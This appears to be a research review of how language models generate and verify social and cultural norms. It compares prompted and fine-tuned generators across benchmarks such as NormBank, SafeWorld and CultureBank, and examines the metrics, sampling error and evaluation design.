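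NormSage's correctness check has few of these features. It asks the same model one broad question and supplies no new evidence. A developer could instead ask separately whether the sentence states a norm, which group it concerns and whether members of that group would recognise it. The developer could also give the model a written account of the group's customs. These changes follow from the maths and fact-checking results, but they would need testing on norms.

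Trained classifiers did badly in NormSage's tests. The BART model trained on Social-Chem-101 was the worst at judging correctness, and the one trained on GPT-3's grounding judgments did much worse than GPT-3. These results don't rule out trained classifiers, because both models were small and neither was trained on labels from the people whose norms it judged.

### What counts as correct

A norm could be "correct" because the model labels it plausible, because raters agree with it, or because the group in question holds it. A norm can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, and NormSage's checks and tests measure different ones.

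The 0.7 threshold selects only for plausibility to GPT-3. Such scores can depend heavily on the prompt. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* had models estimate what share of people would agree with rules from Social-Chem-101. For rules from r/confessions, the distance between the Arctic model's estimates and the human annotators' was 0.47 with one prompt format and 1.36 with another.

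The phrase "correct/acceptable" also mixes accuracy with approval. For example, one of NormSage's norms is that in Pakistani culture it is not uncommon for a bride and groom to meet for the first time on their wedding day. A model might answer "no" because it rates the claim as false or the custom as unacceptable. If approval affects the answer, the filter will remove some accurate norms, most likely those of groups whose customs the model's training discouraged.

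The test on 100 norms and the 1-to-5 correctness ratings both measure agreement among raters. For the ratings, Fung and colleagues asked workers whether, to the best of their knowledge, people agree that the norm holds, so each rating is a guess about other people. Keeping only norms with at least three matching labels also removes many disputed cases, so the checkers would probably do worse on unfiltered output.

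Finding out whether a group holds a norm requires evidence from the group. Fung and colleagues came closest to collecting it. They showed annotators pairs of contradictory norms from different cultures, with the cultures' names hidden. Annotators familiar with both cultures matched the norms to the right culture 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 91% for Western and Muslim norms to 73% for African American and Caucasian American ones. But annotators can match a popular stereotype to a culture as easily as a real custom, and Fung and colleagues acknowledge that some of their norms may be stereotypical.

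The problem disappears when somebody has written the rule down in advance. In *NormGym* (2026), agents have to work out hidden norms by interacting with others, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores their stated beliefs against the true rule. In one case Claude Opus 5 correctly described how a queue bends to the left but added two constraints that weren't part of the norm. The judge could mark those as errors because it had the rule in front of it. (People generally agreed with the judge's scores, but they saw its score and reasons before giving their own.)

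Surveys can supply a partial answer key for everyday norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared each participant's average error in predicting norm ratings with a model's error on the same scenarios. For the United States, models estimate everyday norms more accurately than most individual participants. A good current model may therefore judge American norms better than a single crowdworker.

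That advantage may not hold in other societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) finds that models understate how much norms differ across cultures. A model with this bias could write an American norm for another country and then approve it, and a checker from a different company might well approve it too.

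## Whether prompted models write different rules

Two generators can score equally well for correctness and still write different rules. One might write that it is rude to talk in a library, while the other adds that it is fine to ask the librarian for help. The second rule contains a constraint, which is a condition on the setting, role, person or behaviour under which a norm holds. A generator that leaves out such conditions writes prototypical norms, which fit the usual version of a situation but not the exceptions.

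Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) compared trained and prompted models in *NORMBANK* and concluded that GPT-3's rules, though often correct, may be more prototypical than a trained model's. Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker than they suggest.

### Writing the conditions instead of the rule

NormBank contains 155,000 norms. Each record names a setting, a behaviour and one of three labels. "Expected" behaviour is obligatory or very likely, "okay" behaviour is allowed or fairly likely, and "unexpected" behaviour is taboo or very unlikely. The generator has to write the constraints that make the label true. In one record, smoking a cigar in a limousine is "okay" if the smoker is an adult, the other passenger is not a young child and doesn't mind smoke, and the limousine's rules don't forbid it.

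The task is hard because constraints can change a judgment together even when none of them does so alone, and a model that judges each one separately will miss this. For example, it is normally okay for a waiter to drink soda, and it is normally okay to drink soda while working, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while working.

Most norm corpora start from a situation and ask what people should do in it. To get unusual norms for NormBank, Ziems and colleagues instead gave US crowdworkers a setting and a behaviour and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. This makes people look for exceptions. For example, Delphi rated yelling and clenching your fists as inappropriate, but NormBank lists it as fine when riding a roller coaster.

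Together, the pay and supervision encouraged detailed, varied answers. Workers earned a bonus for every extra constraint, and a program flagged workers whose answers hardly varied. Before the main task, the researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of about 2,500 trial submissions.

GPT-3 also contributed to the human data by supplying the lists of roles and behaviours for each setting. The researchers prompted it for both expected and unexpected behaviours. Workers could type in their own constraints, but for roles they did so only 9% of the time. Comparing GPT-3 with these norms therefore means comparing it partly with its own output, such as its list of people who might be in a casino.

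### BART against GPT-3

The researchers fine-tuned BART, GPT-2 and T5 on about 125,000 of the norms. BART, with 406 million parameters, did best. They also prompted two versions of GPT-3 with seven of the training norms.

Human raters judged each output on four criteria. A situation was "correct" if the label was true under the constraints, and "sensible" if all the constraints could hold at once. A single constraint was "relevant" if it related to the norm without being redundant, and "normative" if it helped express a human rule or expectation.

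| Source of the constraints | Constraints per norm | ROUGE-L | Correct (%) | Sensible (%) | Relevant (%) | Normative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, nucleus sampling | 1.62 | 75.8 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 91.9 |
| BART, beam search | 1.70 | 77.1 | 36.0 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 5.31 | 44.2 | 49.0 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 2.34 | 51.7 | 61.1 | 95.0 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
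| Crowdworkers | 2.68 | – | 55.0 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 72.9 |

The later GPT-3 wrote correct situations more often than BART but relevant constraints less often. BART's best figures come from different runs. Beam search gave it the highest ROUGE-L (similarity to the human-written answer) but only 36% correct, while the 46% and 97% figures come from nucleus sampling.

The size of GPT-3's lead on correctness is uncertain. The paper describes 300 rated items for each system, but all 18 of the trained models' correctness and sensibleness scores are multiples of 2%. That would be unlikely unless raters judged only 50 situations per run, in which case the margin of error on BART's 46% is about 14 points. GPT-3 still beat every run of every trained model, so the lead itself is probably real.

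GPT-3's lead over the crowdworkers is weaker. Even with 300 items each, a difference of six points is within sampling error.

### Does GPT-3 leave out the exceptions?

Ziems and colleagues infer, partly from similarity scores, that GPT-3 writes a few safe constraints and misses the rest of what a person would have written. GPT-3 scored higher than BART on BLEU (28.6 against 23.1), which they treat as a measure of precision, but far lower on ROUGE-L, which they treat as a measure of recall.

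The other results don't fit this. T5 with beam search wrote barely one constraint per norm, while the human-written norms average 2.7, yet its ROUGE-L of 68.3 was well above GPT-3's 51.7. One constraint can't cover most of a list, so the higher ROUGE-L probably again reflects the style the trained models learned. BLEU also penalises outputs shorter than the reference, which could have lowered BART's score.

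By a simple count, however, BART left out more constraints than GPT-3 did. BART wrote 1.6 constraints per norm, GPT-3 wrote 2.3 and people wrote 2.7. Multiplying each count by the share of constraints that were relevant gives about 1.6 for BART, 2.1 for GPT-3 and 2.2 for people.

The constraint count isn't a good guide to GPT-3's own tendencies, however, because the prompt probably influenced it. The seven example norms in the prompt contain 15 constraints, or 2.1 each, close to what davinci-003 wrote. The template also ends with "all of the following are true", which encourages a list. Davinci-002 received the same prompt and wrote 5.3 constraints per norm, so the two versions of GPT-3 differed from each other more than davinci-003 or BART differed from people.

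The qualitative evidence consists of two printed examples. In the first, both models explain when people would expect someone to leave a backyard gate open. GPT-3 does underspecify here, answering only that the person is the homeowner. BART adds that the owner might be working outside, which gives a reason for the open gate.

The second example concerns when it is unexpected to drink milk on an athletic field. GPT-3 answers that it is unexpected for people who aren't the coach and aren't hydrating, when the weather is warm. BART answers that it is unexpected for athletes who are playing sports. BART's answer is the one most people would give, while GPT-3's is a muddle of words associated with sport. The example therefore doesn't support the researchers' explanation that the conventional answer misled GPT-3.

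The milk example also shows why counting constraints doesn't measure how specific a norm is. GPT-3 wrote three conditions, but "not the coach" excludes hardly anyone. A better measure would ask how much the conditions narrow the situation down. If $p(C \mid s)$ is the share of people or occasions in setting $s$ that meet the conditions $C$, then their specificity in bits is

$$I(C \mid s) = -\log_2 p(C \mid s).$$

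Suppose 20 people are on the field, including one coach and ten players. "Not the coach" rules out one person and gives about 0.07 bits of information, while "playing sports" rules out ten and gives one bit. NormBank's results don't include a measure of this kind, so it is still unclear whether GPT-3 underspecifies in general.

### What a majority vote rewards

The crowdworkers' norms scored only 55% for correctness, and their constraints scored lower for normativity than those of any model, trained or prompted. The crowdworkers may have written worse norms, or they may have followed the researchers' instructions and produced unusual norms that the raters didn't recognise.

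Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether it is normal for Cambodians to honour their ancestors on the Cambodian New Year. One, who probably knew the festival, marked it as normal. Another, who was unfamiliar with the festival and so had little to go on except what seemed usual, marked it as unexpected.

Correctness was a majority vote, which makes this effect stronger. Suppose that three raters judge each norm and that a share $k$ of possible raters would recognise it as true. The chance that it passes is

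$$P(\text{pass}) = k^3 + 3k^2(1-k).$$

A true norm that 30% of raters recognise passes only 22% of the time, compared with 97% for a conventional norm that 90% recognise. A generator can therefore raise its score by avoiding unusual norms, without becoming more accurate about the situations it describes.

Unfamiliarity can't explain all of the workers' low score. In 17.5% of their situations, the constraints couldn't all be true at once, which is a mistake regardless of the custom. The bonus for each extra constraint may have encouraged workers to pad their lists, which would also explain why raters found 18% of the constraints irrelevant.

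GPT-3 appeared to outperform people because it contradicted itself less often and so had fewer of these incoherent situations. It was no better than people at judging the coherent ones. Assuming that no incoherent situation was counted as correct, about 67% of the workers' coherent situations were correct, compared with 64% of GPT-3's and 46% of BART's.

The same adjustment makes BART look worse. It learned to write coherent, relevant and fairly short lists of constraints, but more than half the time the label didn't follow from them. Ziems and colleagues conclude that prompting can complement fine-tuning but may not fully replace it, and that a mixture of the two may work best.

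### Asking for exceptions

A prompted model may leave out exceptions simply because nobody has asked for them. Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked for them in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, where they had models write contexts that would make actions from Social-Chem-101 more or less acceptable. For example, setting a fire becomes more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge.

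They preferred free text to NormBank's categories, which they considered too rigid for complex situations. In the dataset they built, the added contexts average 11.7 words, longer than an entire average rule in Social-Chem-101, so a model-written norm can be long and conditional when the task requires it.

Human raters judged 56% of GPT-3's contexts valid, meaning that they made the action more or less acceptable, as requested. The researchers also scored how much each context changed the judgment, giving full credit for a significant change and half credit for a slight one. GPT-3 scored 0.37 out of 1.

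The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter student model, first on GPT-3's contexts and then on its own. At each stage, a classifier trained on human ratings discarded weak contexts. The final student's contexts were valid 71% of the time and scored 0.56 for the size of the change. Training therefore helped a small model write more consequential contexts than GPT-3 wrote from a prompt.

The comparison with newer models is less clear. The critic passed 53% of GPT-3's contexts, 71% of ChatGPT's, 77% of GPT-4's and 86% of the student's. But the same critic had selected the student's training data, so the student was trained to produce contexts that the critic passes. Human raters gave the student 71%, 15 points lower than the critic did, but rated GPT-3 slightly higher than the critic did. Rao and colleagues report no human ratings for GPT-4, but if the critic's scores are as close to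 human ratings for GPT-4 as they are for GPT-3, people might well have rated GPT-4 above the student.

Their results show that a validity score can miss large differences in variety. They drew ten contexts per action and counted the distinct valid ones, treating two contexts as duplicates when each implied the other. A first-round student trained on varied contexts produced 5.1 distinct valid contexts out of ten, while one trained on only the most probable context for each action produced 2.5. When repeats were included, the two students produced nearly the same number of valid contexts (6.0 against 5.7).

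The researchers made this count only for the students, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3 repeated itself more or less than they did.

Longer rules can also contain irrelevant conditions. The final student's errors include "staying up all night while in a relationship", where the relationship doesn't matter, and a chess team made up of people convicted of a serious crime, which is specific but absurd. Both would raise a score based on length.

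### Longer answers and less agreement

The newest evidence on length comes from advice-giving, a task similar to norm writing. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel of usually three guests discusses listeners' problems. In one dilemma, a listener's boss gives her the dull jobs and comments on her colleague's bikini pictures, and in another, a listener's wife almost never takes off her headphones.

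The researchers gave each model the dilemma in Danish, ending with a question such as "What should I do?", and let it answer freely. A second model extracted every action that the answer recommended or advised against. The researchers processed the panel's discussion in the same way, which gave an average of eight solutions per dilemma. A third model then matched the two lists. Two solutions matched only if they had the same actions in the same order, the same conditions and the same people.

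They combined two measures. Write $A$ for the matched pairs on which the model and the panel agree, $C$ for the matched pairs on which they conflict, and $S_m$ and $S_p$ for all the solutions from the model and the panel:

$$\text{SAA} = \frac{|A|}{|S_m| + |S_p|}, \qquad \text{EAA} = \frac{|A|}{|A| + |C|}.$$

Stated agreement accuracy (SAA) measures how much of the combined advice the two sides share. Explicit agreement accuracy measures how often they agree on actions that both mention. The final score is the average of the two. If each solution has only one match, SAA can't exceed 0.5 and the average can't exceed 0.75, so the score isn't a percentage of agreement.

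Mistral Small 3.2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, scored highest at 0.568. Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were statistically tied, at 0.522, 0.521 and 0.516. Odin Large, from a Danish provider, scored lowest at 0.484. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that size doesn't correlate with alignment. They observe that Mistral Small tends to give shorter, more general advice, while larger models often write long, detailed answers that share the panel's intent but differ in the specifics.

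GPT-5's sample answer to a pregnant listener shows the difference. She asks how to divide Christmas Eves between her divorced parents and her partner's parents. GPT-5 proposes three systems, with year-by-year schedules to 2024, and adds a review each January and advice on the baby's bedtime. A radio panel is unlikely to suggest the January review.

The first measure penalises such answers. Suppose the panel offers eight solutions and a model offers eight, of which four match and agree. SAA is 4/16, or 0.25. If the model adds 16 more suggestions that the panel never raised, SAA falls to 4/32, or 0.125, even if all 16 are sensible. The matching rules have a similar effect, because a suggestion with an added condition may no longer match the panel's simpler version. Kostiuk and colleagues show that the second measure doesn't depend on length, but they rank models by the average. Mistral Small's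 lead may therefore reflect brevity as much as a better grasp of Danish norms. Cutting every model's answer to the same number of suggestions would help separate these explanations.

They also describe Mistral Small's language as vaguer, with phrases such as "you could consider". The word counts only partly support this. Modal verbs make up 2.3% of Mistral Small's words, compared with 1.4% to 1.7% for the other models. But hedges such as "maybe" make up about 0.5%, the same as for the much larger Mistral Large 3. GPT-5 has the lowest share of hedges, at 0.2%.

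The data may also be unrepresentative, because guests on a popular broadcast may avoid controversial opinions and the producers may prefer entertaining dilemmas to common ones. Annotators checked 300 of the extracted dilemmas and found that 47 lacked important information from the broadcast, so the panel sometimes had context that the models lacked. Gemma 3 was both the matching model and one of the models being ranked. The researchers checked each stage against human annotations, and annotators found problems in only 4.2% of the matches, but nobody tested whether the final score agrees with people's judgments of how similar two answers are.

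The prompted models in the study differed in style. A developer who switches from GPT-5 to Mistral Small may get shorter and more general advice from the same prompt. None of the models was a fine-tuned generator, so the study can't show how one would compare.

### Accurate about the average

Models' estimates of what people find appropriate are indirect evidence about conventionality. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average American rating of 555 scenarios than any of the 555 participants did, and three later models were each closer than at least 96% of participants.

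The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating while participants gave their own. Even so, a model that predicts the average view this well should be able to write conventional rules. The comparison doesn't show whether it can also identify the exceptions, because an average hides them.

GPT-4.5's largest errors resemble the milk example. It rated the appropriateness of running at a football game 7.8 out of 9, while people rated it 4.6. The model's rating may have been based on the players, who normally run, and the participants' ratings on spectators. GPT-4.5 also rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4. Errors were correlated across all four models.

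The models distinguish strongly between behaviours but make much the same distinctions in every society. The four models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated differences between societies at 43% to 49% of their measured size. Within a single society, however, they spread their ratings of different behaviours over a wider range than people did.

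Both studies measure ratings of scenarios that researchers wrote. A model could rate an exception correctly and still never include it in the rules it writes.

Research on other kinds of writing suggests that language models produce less varied text than people do. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares stories from ten models with human ones and finds that people's stories are consistently less similar to each other. The leading commercial models could imitate a human narrative, but their narratives lacked the diversity of human ones. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which is part of most current chatbots' training, reduces variation in style and expression. It also cites work in which training on model-written text reduced diversity and more random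 sampling didn't restore it. If the same is true of norms, a prompted model may write rules that are each as good as a person's but more similar to each other.

### A test for current models

No published study appears to compare the length, conditions and variety of norms written by 2026 models with those of norms written by a trained generator. Zhang and colleagues come close by comparing a trained generator with prompted ones, but their main results are scores for quality and similarity to references. Their quality ratings include completeness, which measures how much of the reference norm an output covers, not whether it adds true exceptions of its own.

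A suitable experiment would use one base model in two ways, fine-tuned on a norm corpus and prompted with a few examples from the same corpus. Using the same base model would remove the size difference that complicates comparing BART with GPT-3. A leading commercial model and a group of crowdworkers would serve as comparisons. The situations would include common and deliberately unusual ones from the part of NormBank that the model hadn't trained on.

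Each source would write ten norms per situation. The human norms should come from ten workers writing one each, because a single worker asked for ten would also repeat themselves. The prompted models would do the task twice, first with a plain request and then with a request for exceptions and opposing views. The second request could follow the prompt in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025), which gives GPT-4o a statement from Social-Chem-101, such as one about not feeling obliged to attend family reunions, and asks for two perspectives that agree and two that disagree, each with an explanation.

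The researchers would then count words and hedges, estimate how far the conditions narrow each situation, and count distinct norms using Rao and colleagues' method. They would also survey the relevant population to measure how conventional each norm is, and separately ask people who know the setting, such as nurses for a hospital or Cambodians for the Cambodian New Year, whether the norm is true. Keeping the two judgments separate would allow a norm that few people have heard of to count as correct.

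Comparing the two requests would help locate the cause of any difference. If the prompted model matches the workers only when the prompt includes a request for exceptions, it can produce them but leaves them out by default, and a better prompt is enough. If it still writes fewer true exceptions than the fine-tuned copy of the same model, training on the corpus adds something that prompting can't elicit.

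## Whether larger models make norm training unnecessary

Most tests so far have compared a small trained model with a much larger prompted one, so they varied method and size together. Zhang and colleagues come closest to separating the two. Their system, NormCraft, uses one model to write norms and another to apply them. They tested current open models of five sizes, each with and without training on norms, and prompted three closed commercial models to do the same job.

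### How NormCraft trains its generator

Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,290 training examples are based on 610 norm statements covering 124 countries and regions, about five statements per place. For 340 of the statements, the training set has all three kinds of scene, in which the person follows the norm, breaks it or has yet to act. The other 270 have only a scene in which someone breaks the norm.

In one scene, a host in Iran offers a dinner guest more food, and the guest hasn't answered yet. The generator has to write that a guest should first decline politely and then accept. In another, a visitor in Iraq follows the host into a side room and keeps talking there, away from the family. The generator has to state the usual practice (staying with the group), how the visitor departs from it, and why the practice exists. Training on examples of norms both followed and broken should teach a model not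 to treat whatever people do in a scene as the local custom.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, in 37 minutes on one graphics processor. Preparing the data took more work. After several rounds of checks, they had 6,674 usable examples, five times as many as they used for training.

The generator writes up to three norms in JSON. A program checks the format and puts the norms into the prompt of a second model, the responder, which answers the user. In the main tests, the responder is Qwen3.5-4B with its weights frozen. All generators supply norms to the same responder, so differences in its answers come from the norms.

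Most of the test questions come from two benchmarks. For *SafeWorld*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo write norms and laws for 50 countries, had people check them, and built user queries around them. NormCraft's tests use 483 of the queries about norms. In 291 of these, someone breaks a norm in a named country. In another 116, the conduct would break norms in some places, but the query doesn't name a place. In the other 76, people follow the norm. CultureBank, a collection of customs that people described on TikTok and Reddit, supplied another 1,885 questions.

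### What Coverage and Faithfulness measure

Both benchmarks have a reference norm for each question, which neither the generator nor the responder sees. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lists the claims about norms in the responder's answer and decides which of them match the reference. Write $n_i$ for the number of claims in answer $i$ and $m_i$ for the number that match. Over $N$ answers,

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[m_i > 0], \qquad \text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{m_i}{\max(n_i, 1)}.$$

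Coverage is the share of answers that mention the reference norm at all. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims that match that norm.

Suppose the reference norm is that a green hat is an offensive gift in China. An answer that makes only this point scores 1 for both Coverage and Faithfulness. A second answer that also says people avoid giving clocks, present gifts with both hands and often refuse a gift at first scores 1 for Coverage but only 0.25 for Faithfulness. A third that discusses only wrapping paper scores 0 for both. Averaged over the three answers, Coverage is 67% and Faithfulness is 42%.

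The extra claims about clocks and refusals may all be true, so faithfulness measures how closely an answer keeps to one reference norm, not whether the answer is accurate. A generator can raise its faithfulness score by writing less.

### Training against three examples

The prompted Qwen3.5-9B received instructions, either alone or with three examples from the training set. The last four rows of the table give the judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the generated norms themselves agree with the references. The held-out set consists of new norm statements that went through the same pipeline as the training data.

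| Test | Instructions only | Three examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWorld, Coverage (%) | 72.7 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| SafeWorld, Faithfulness (%) | 43.4 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| CultureBank, Coverage (%) | 67.7 | 74.9 | 81.6 |
| CultureBank, Faithfulness (%) | 18.6 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| Norm quality, held-out set | 0.660 | 0.763 | 0.828 |
| Norm quality, SafeWorld | 0.478 | 0.571 | 0.586 |
| Norm quality, CultureBank | 0.463 | 0.565 | 0.597 |
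| Norm quality, Moral Stories | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.831 |

Including three examples in the prompt produced between a third and three-fifths of the improvement in Coverage and Faithfulness that training produced, and a larger share of the improvement in norm quality.

Training seems to have helped mostly by showing the model how to pick out one relevant custom and phrase it, and probably not by teaching it new customs. About five norms per country can't cover much of a test set. When Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained generator the three training norms closest to each question, its SafeWorld Coverage fell from 72.7% to 66.3%. Complete examples, which also show how to choose and phrase a norm, did help. NormSage's frames gave GPT-3 similar guidance.

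The trained generator's lead over prompting with three examples is also small enough to be in doubt. Two annotators scored answers to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had produced them. The generator prompted with three examples scored 75.0% for Coverage and 47.6% for Faithfulness, and the trained generator scored 73.0% and 45.8%. The 95% interval for the difference in Coverage runs from 14 points in favour of prompting to 10 points in favour of training, and the interval for Faithfulness runs from 13 points in favour of prompting to 9.4 points in favour of training.

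This is consistent with the judge's scores for the full set. On the same 50 questions, the judge also scored the generator with three examples higher, by 10 points on Coverage, so the sample happened to suit it. But the human check can't confirm the trained generator's lead on the full set. If answers vary as much across all 483 questions as they did in the sample, the margin of error is nearly four points for each measure. The trained generator's 2.7-point lead in Coverage falls within that margin, and its 3.9-point lead in Faithfulness only just exceeds it.

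The human check does support using norms in general. Annotators gave the responder 51.0% for Coverage when it had no norms, 22 points below its score with the trained generator's norms, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

Moral Stories is the exception, where a model prompted with three examples did better than a trained one on meaning but not on wording. The training data concerned the customs of particular countries, and Moral Stories concerns general moral rules, so training may have transferred poorly. Another possible cause is that Moral Stories requires one plain sentence instead of JSON, so a generator gains nothing from having learned to write valid JSON.

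### Training against the largest models

The closed models were Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Zhang and colleagues gave them the same instructions as the untrained Qwen generator. They report no examples in these prompts. They set reasoning to low for Opus and turned it off for the other two.

The table shows how the responder did on SafeWorld when given norms from each generator. The last column covers only queries in which somebody breaks a norm.

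| Norm generator | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) | Faithfulness, broken norms only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 72.7 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 76.8 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 80.5 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9 | 45.9 | 48.4 |

Opus leads on Coverage by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance. On Faithfulness, the trained 9B generator leads Opus and ties with Haiku. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge score the same answers twice, its average scores changed by up to 1.8 points, so a gap of 0.2 is not evidence of a real difference.

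Stronger models are not consistently more faithful here. Opus scores below both Haiku and an untrained open model with 27 billion parameters. Among answers that mention the reference norm, about 59% of the claims match it when Opus supplies the norms, compared with about 69% when the trained generator does. Opus may supply more customs per question, which would make it more likely to include the reference norm but also add claims that don't match it. Some of those claims are probably true, but neither measure counts them as correct.

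The trained generator's result also depends on the 76 queries in which people follow the norm. It scored 45.4% for Faithfulness on these, against 33.7% for Haiku, the best of the closed models. Yin and colleagues had left such queries out of both measures because a good answer to them needn't mention a norm. Without these queries, Haiku and the untrained 27B model move ahead of the trained 9B generator.

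Examples might have helped the closed models too. Three examples raised the untrained 9B generator's Faithfulness by 5.9 points, and a gain half that size would have put Haiku clearly ahead. The comparison therefore shows that brief training can bring a 9B model level with much stronger models given only instructions, but not how the trained model compares with a strong model given a good prompt.

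The trained generator has a clearer lead on a set of 2,315 multiple-choice questions from school social studies. The responder got 94.0% right by itself, 97.7% with the trained generator's norms, and at most 95.2% with norms from a closed model.

### From 0.8 to 27 billion parameters

If scale makes norm training unnecessary, the gain from training should shrink as model size increases. The table shows each Qwen3.5 generator's score before and after training, using the same 4B responder throughout.

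| Generator size | SafeWorld Coverage (%) | SafeWorld Faithfulness (%) | CultureBank Coverage (%) | CultureBank Faithfulness (%) | Held-out norm quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 63.1 → 63.1 | 37.4 → 41.2 | 27.6 → 76.9 | 7.8 → 25.3 | 0.406 → 0.763 |
| 2B | 66.0 → 66.5 | 40.7 → 47.4 | 48.4 → 76.9 | 13.0 → 25.1 | 0.568 → 0.807 |
| 4B | 75.4 → 73.1 | 47.3 → 52.0 | 69.8 → 80.6 | 18.9 → 27.5 | 0.616 → 0.848 |
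| 9B | 72.7 → 76.8 | 43.4 → 53.2 | 67.7 → 81.6 | 18.6 → 28.1 | 0.660 → 0.828 |
| 27B | 80.5 → 78.1 | 52.1 → 55.0 | 75.0 → 81.3 | 21.3 → 29.0 | 0.724 → 0.853 |

On CultureBank and the held-out set, the gain from training shrinks as models get larger, but it never disappears. Training adds 49 points of CultureBank Coverage at 0.8B and 6 points at 27B. After training, the smallest generator writes better norms for the held-out set than the untrained 27B model does, and exactly matches the 9B model prompted with three examples. A developer who needs norms in this style and has to run a small model would therefore benefit considerably from training.

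The results differ on SafeWorld, where training barely changes Coverage at the two smallest sizes and slightly lowers it at 4B and 27B. Training raises Faithfulness by 3 to 10 points at every size, with no steady trend across sizes.

Training raised Faithfulness most at 9B, the size Zhang and colleagues used for their main results. But the untrained 9B model was unusually weak and scored below the untrained 4B model on all four measures of the responder's answers. If it had scored between the untrained 4B and 27B models, training would have added 1 to 6 points of SafeWorld Faithfulness instead of 9.8.

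At 27B parameters, training helped with some queries and hurt with others. Coverage rose from 64.5% to 80.3% when people followed the norm, but fell from 85.9% to 80.4% when they broke a norm in a named country. It also fell from 77.6% to 70.7% when the query named no country. The losses may have occurred because the training examples average only 1.7 norms, although the generator could write up to three. A model that learns to write fewer norms has fewer chances to match the reference. This matters most when the query names no country, because a good answer then has to consider several countries.

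The series doesn't include a 27B generator with examples in its prompt. At 9B, adding three examples to the prompt raised SafeWorld Faithfulness by twice as many points as training did at 27B. A better prompt may therefore help a 27B model more than training does.

Norms from the trained 9B generator raised SafeWorld Coverage for all fourteen responders tested, by 36.4 points for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 13.5 for Qwen3.5-27B. Larger responders gained less partly because they mentioned more norms unprompted, but the 27B responder working alone still mentioned the reference norm only 65.4% of the time. It may have known some of the norms it left out, because for most SafeWorld queries the generator's instructions include the fact that somebody has broken a norm, and a responder working alone doesn't get that information.

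### How much of the gain is format

In an earlier run, the program rejected all 1,383 of Haiku's outputs because Haiku had put code-block markers around its JSON. Zhang and colleagues then removed the markers before checking the format, and Haiku became one of the best generators in the study. They don't describe making a similar fix for the untrained Qwen models.

When an output is rejected on SafeWorld, the responder answers without norms and can still score, whereas on CultureBank the answer counts as zero. This difference probably explains part of why, at 0.8B, training adds 49 points of Coverage on CultureBank but none on SafeWorld.

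Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each generator failed, but their BERTScore results allow a rough estimate. Invalid outputs score zero, whereas even unrelated English sentences usually score above 0.8 on this version of the measure. The untrained 9B generator averaged 0.779 on CultureBank and the trained one 0.874. If their valid outputs were equally close to the references, the program rejected about 11% more of the untrained generator's norms. Excluding those rejected norms would raise its Coverage from 67.7% to about 76%. If its valid outputs averaged only 0.83, barely above unrelated text, the rejected share would be 6% and Coverage about 72%. Format therefore probably accounts for a third to three-fifths of the 14-point gain.

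In the comparison with three examples, the same correction would erase the trained generator's small lead in norm quality on SafeWorld but only reduce its lead on CultureBank.

Formatting failures can't easily explain the whole gain from training at 0.8B. The program would have had to reject nearly two-thirds of the untrained model's output, but the model's BERTScore on the held-out set suggests a rejection rate between 17% and 28%. Unless the untrained model failed the format far more often on CultureBank, many of its correctly formatted norms must have been bad enough to mislead the responder.

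Bad norms can make a responder worse. With no norms, the responder tested by Zhang and colleagues scored 81.3% on CultureBank Coverage. Its score fell to 45.3% when they skipped the generator and gave it norms found by keyword search. With norms from the trained 9B generator, it scored 81.6%, barely above the score without norms. On this benchmark, training mostly kept the generator from lowering Coverage, though it did improve Faithfulness, from 17.2% without norms to 28.1%.

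### Knowing a norm and applying it

Other studies suggest that large models often have the relevant norm but fail to apply it. GPT-4-turbo wrote the reference norms in SafeWorld, yet Yin and colleagues found that its own answers covered only 38% of the norms and laws at issue. A 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on 45,746 pairs of better and worse answers covered 52%. GPT-4-turbo reached only 51% even with the correct norms in its prompt. The trained model's biggest advantage was in choosing the right kind of response, such as whether to give a warning. Its Faithfulness was slightly lower than GPT-4-turbo's (14.9% against 16.2%), although Yin and colleagues write that it beats GPT-4-turbo on every dimension. These are 2024 models, and the smaller one was trained to write answers rather than norms.

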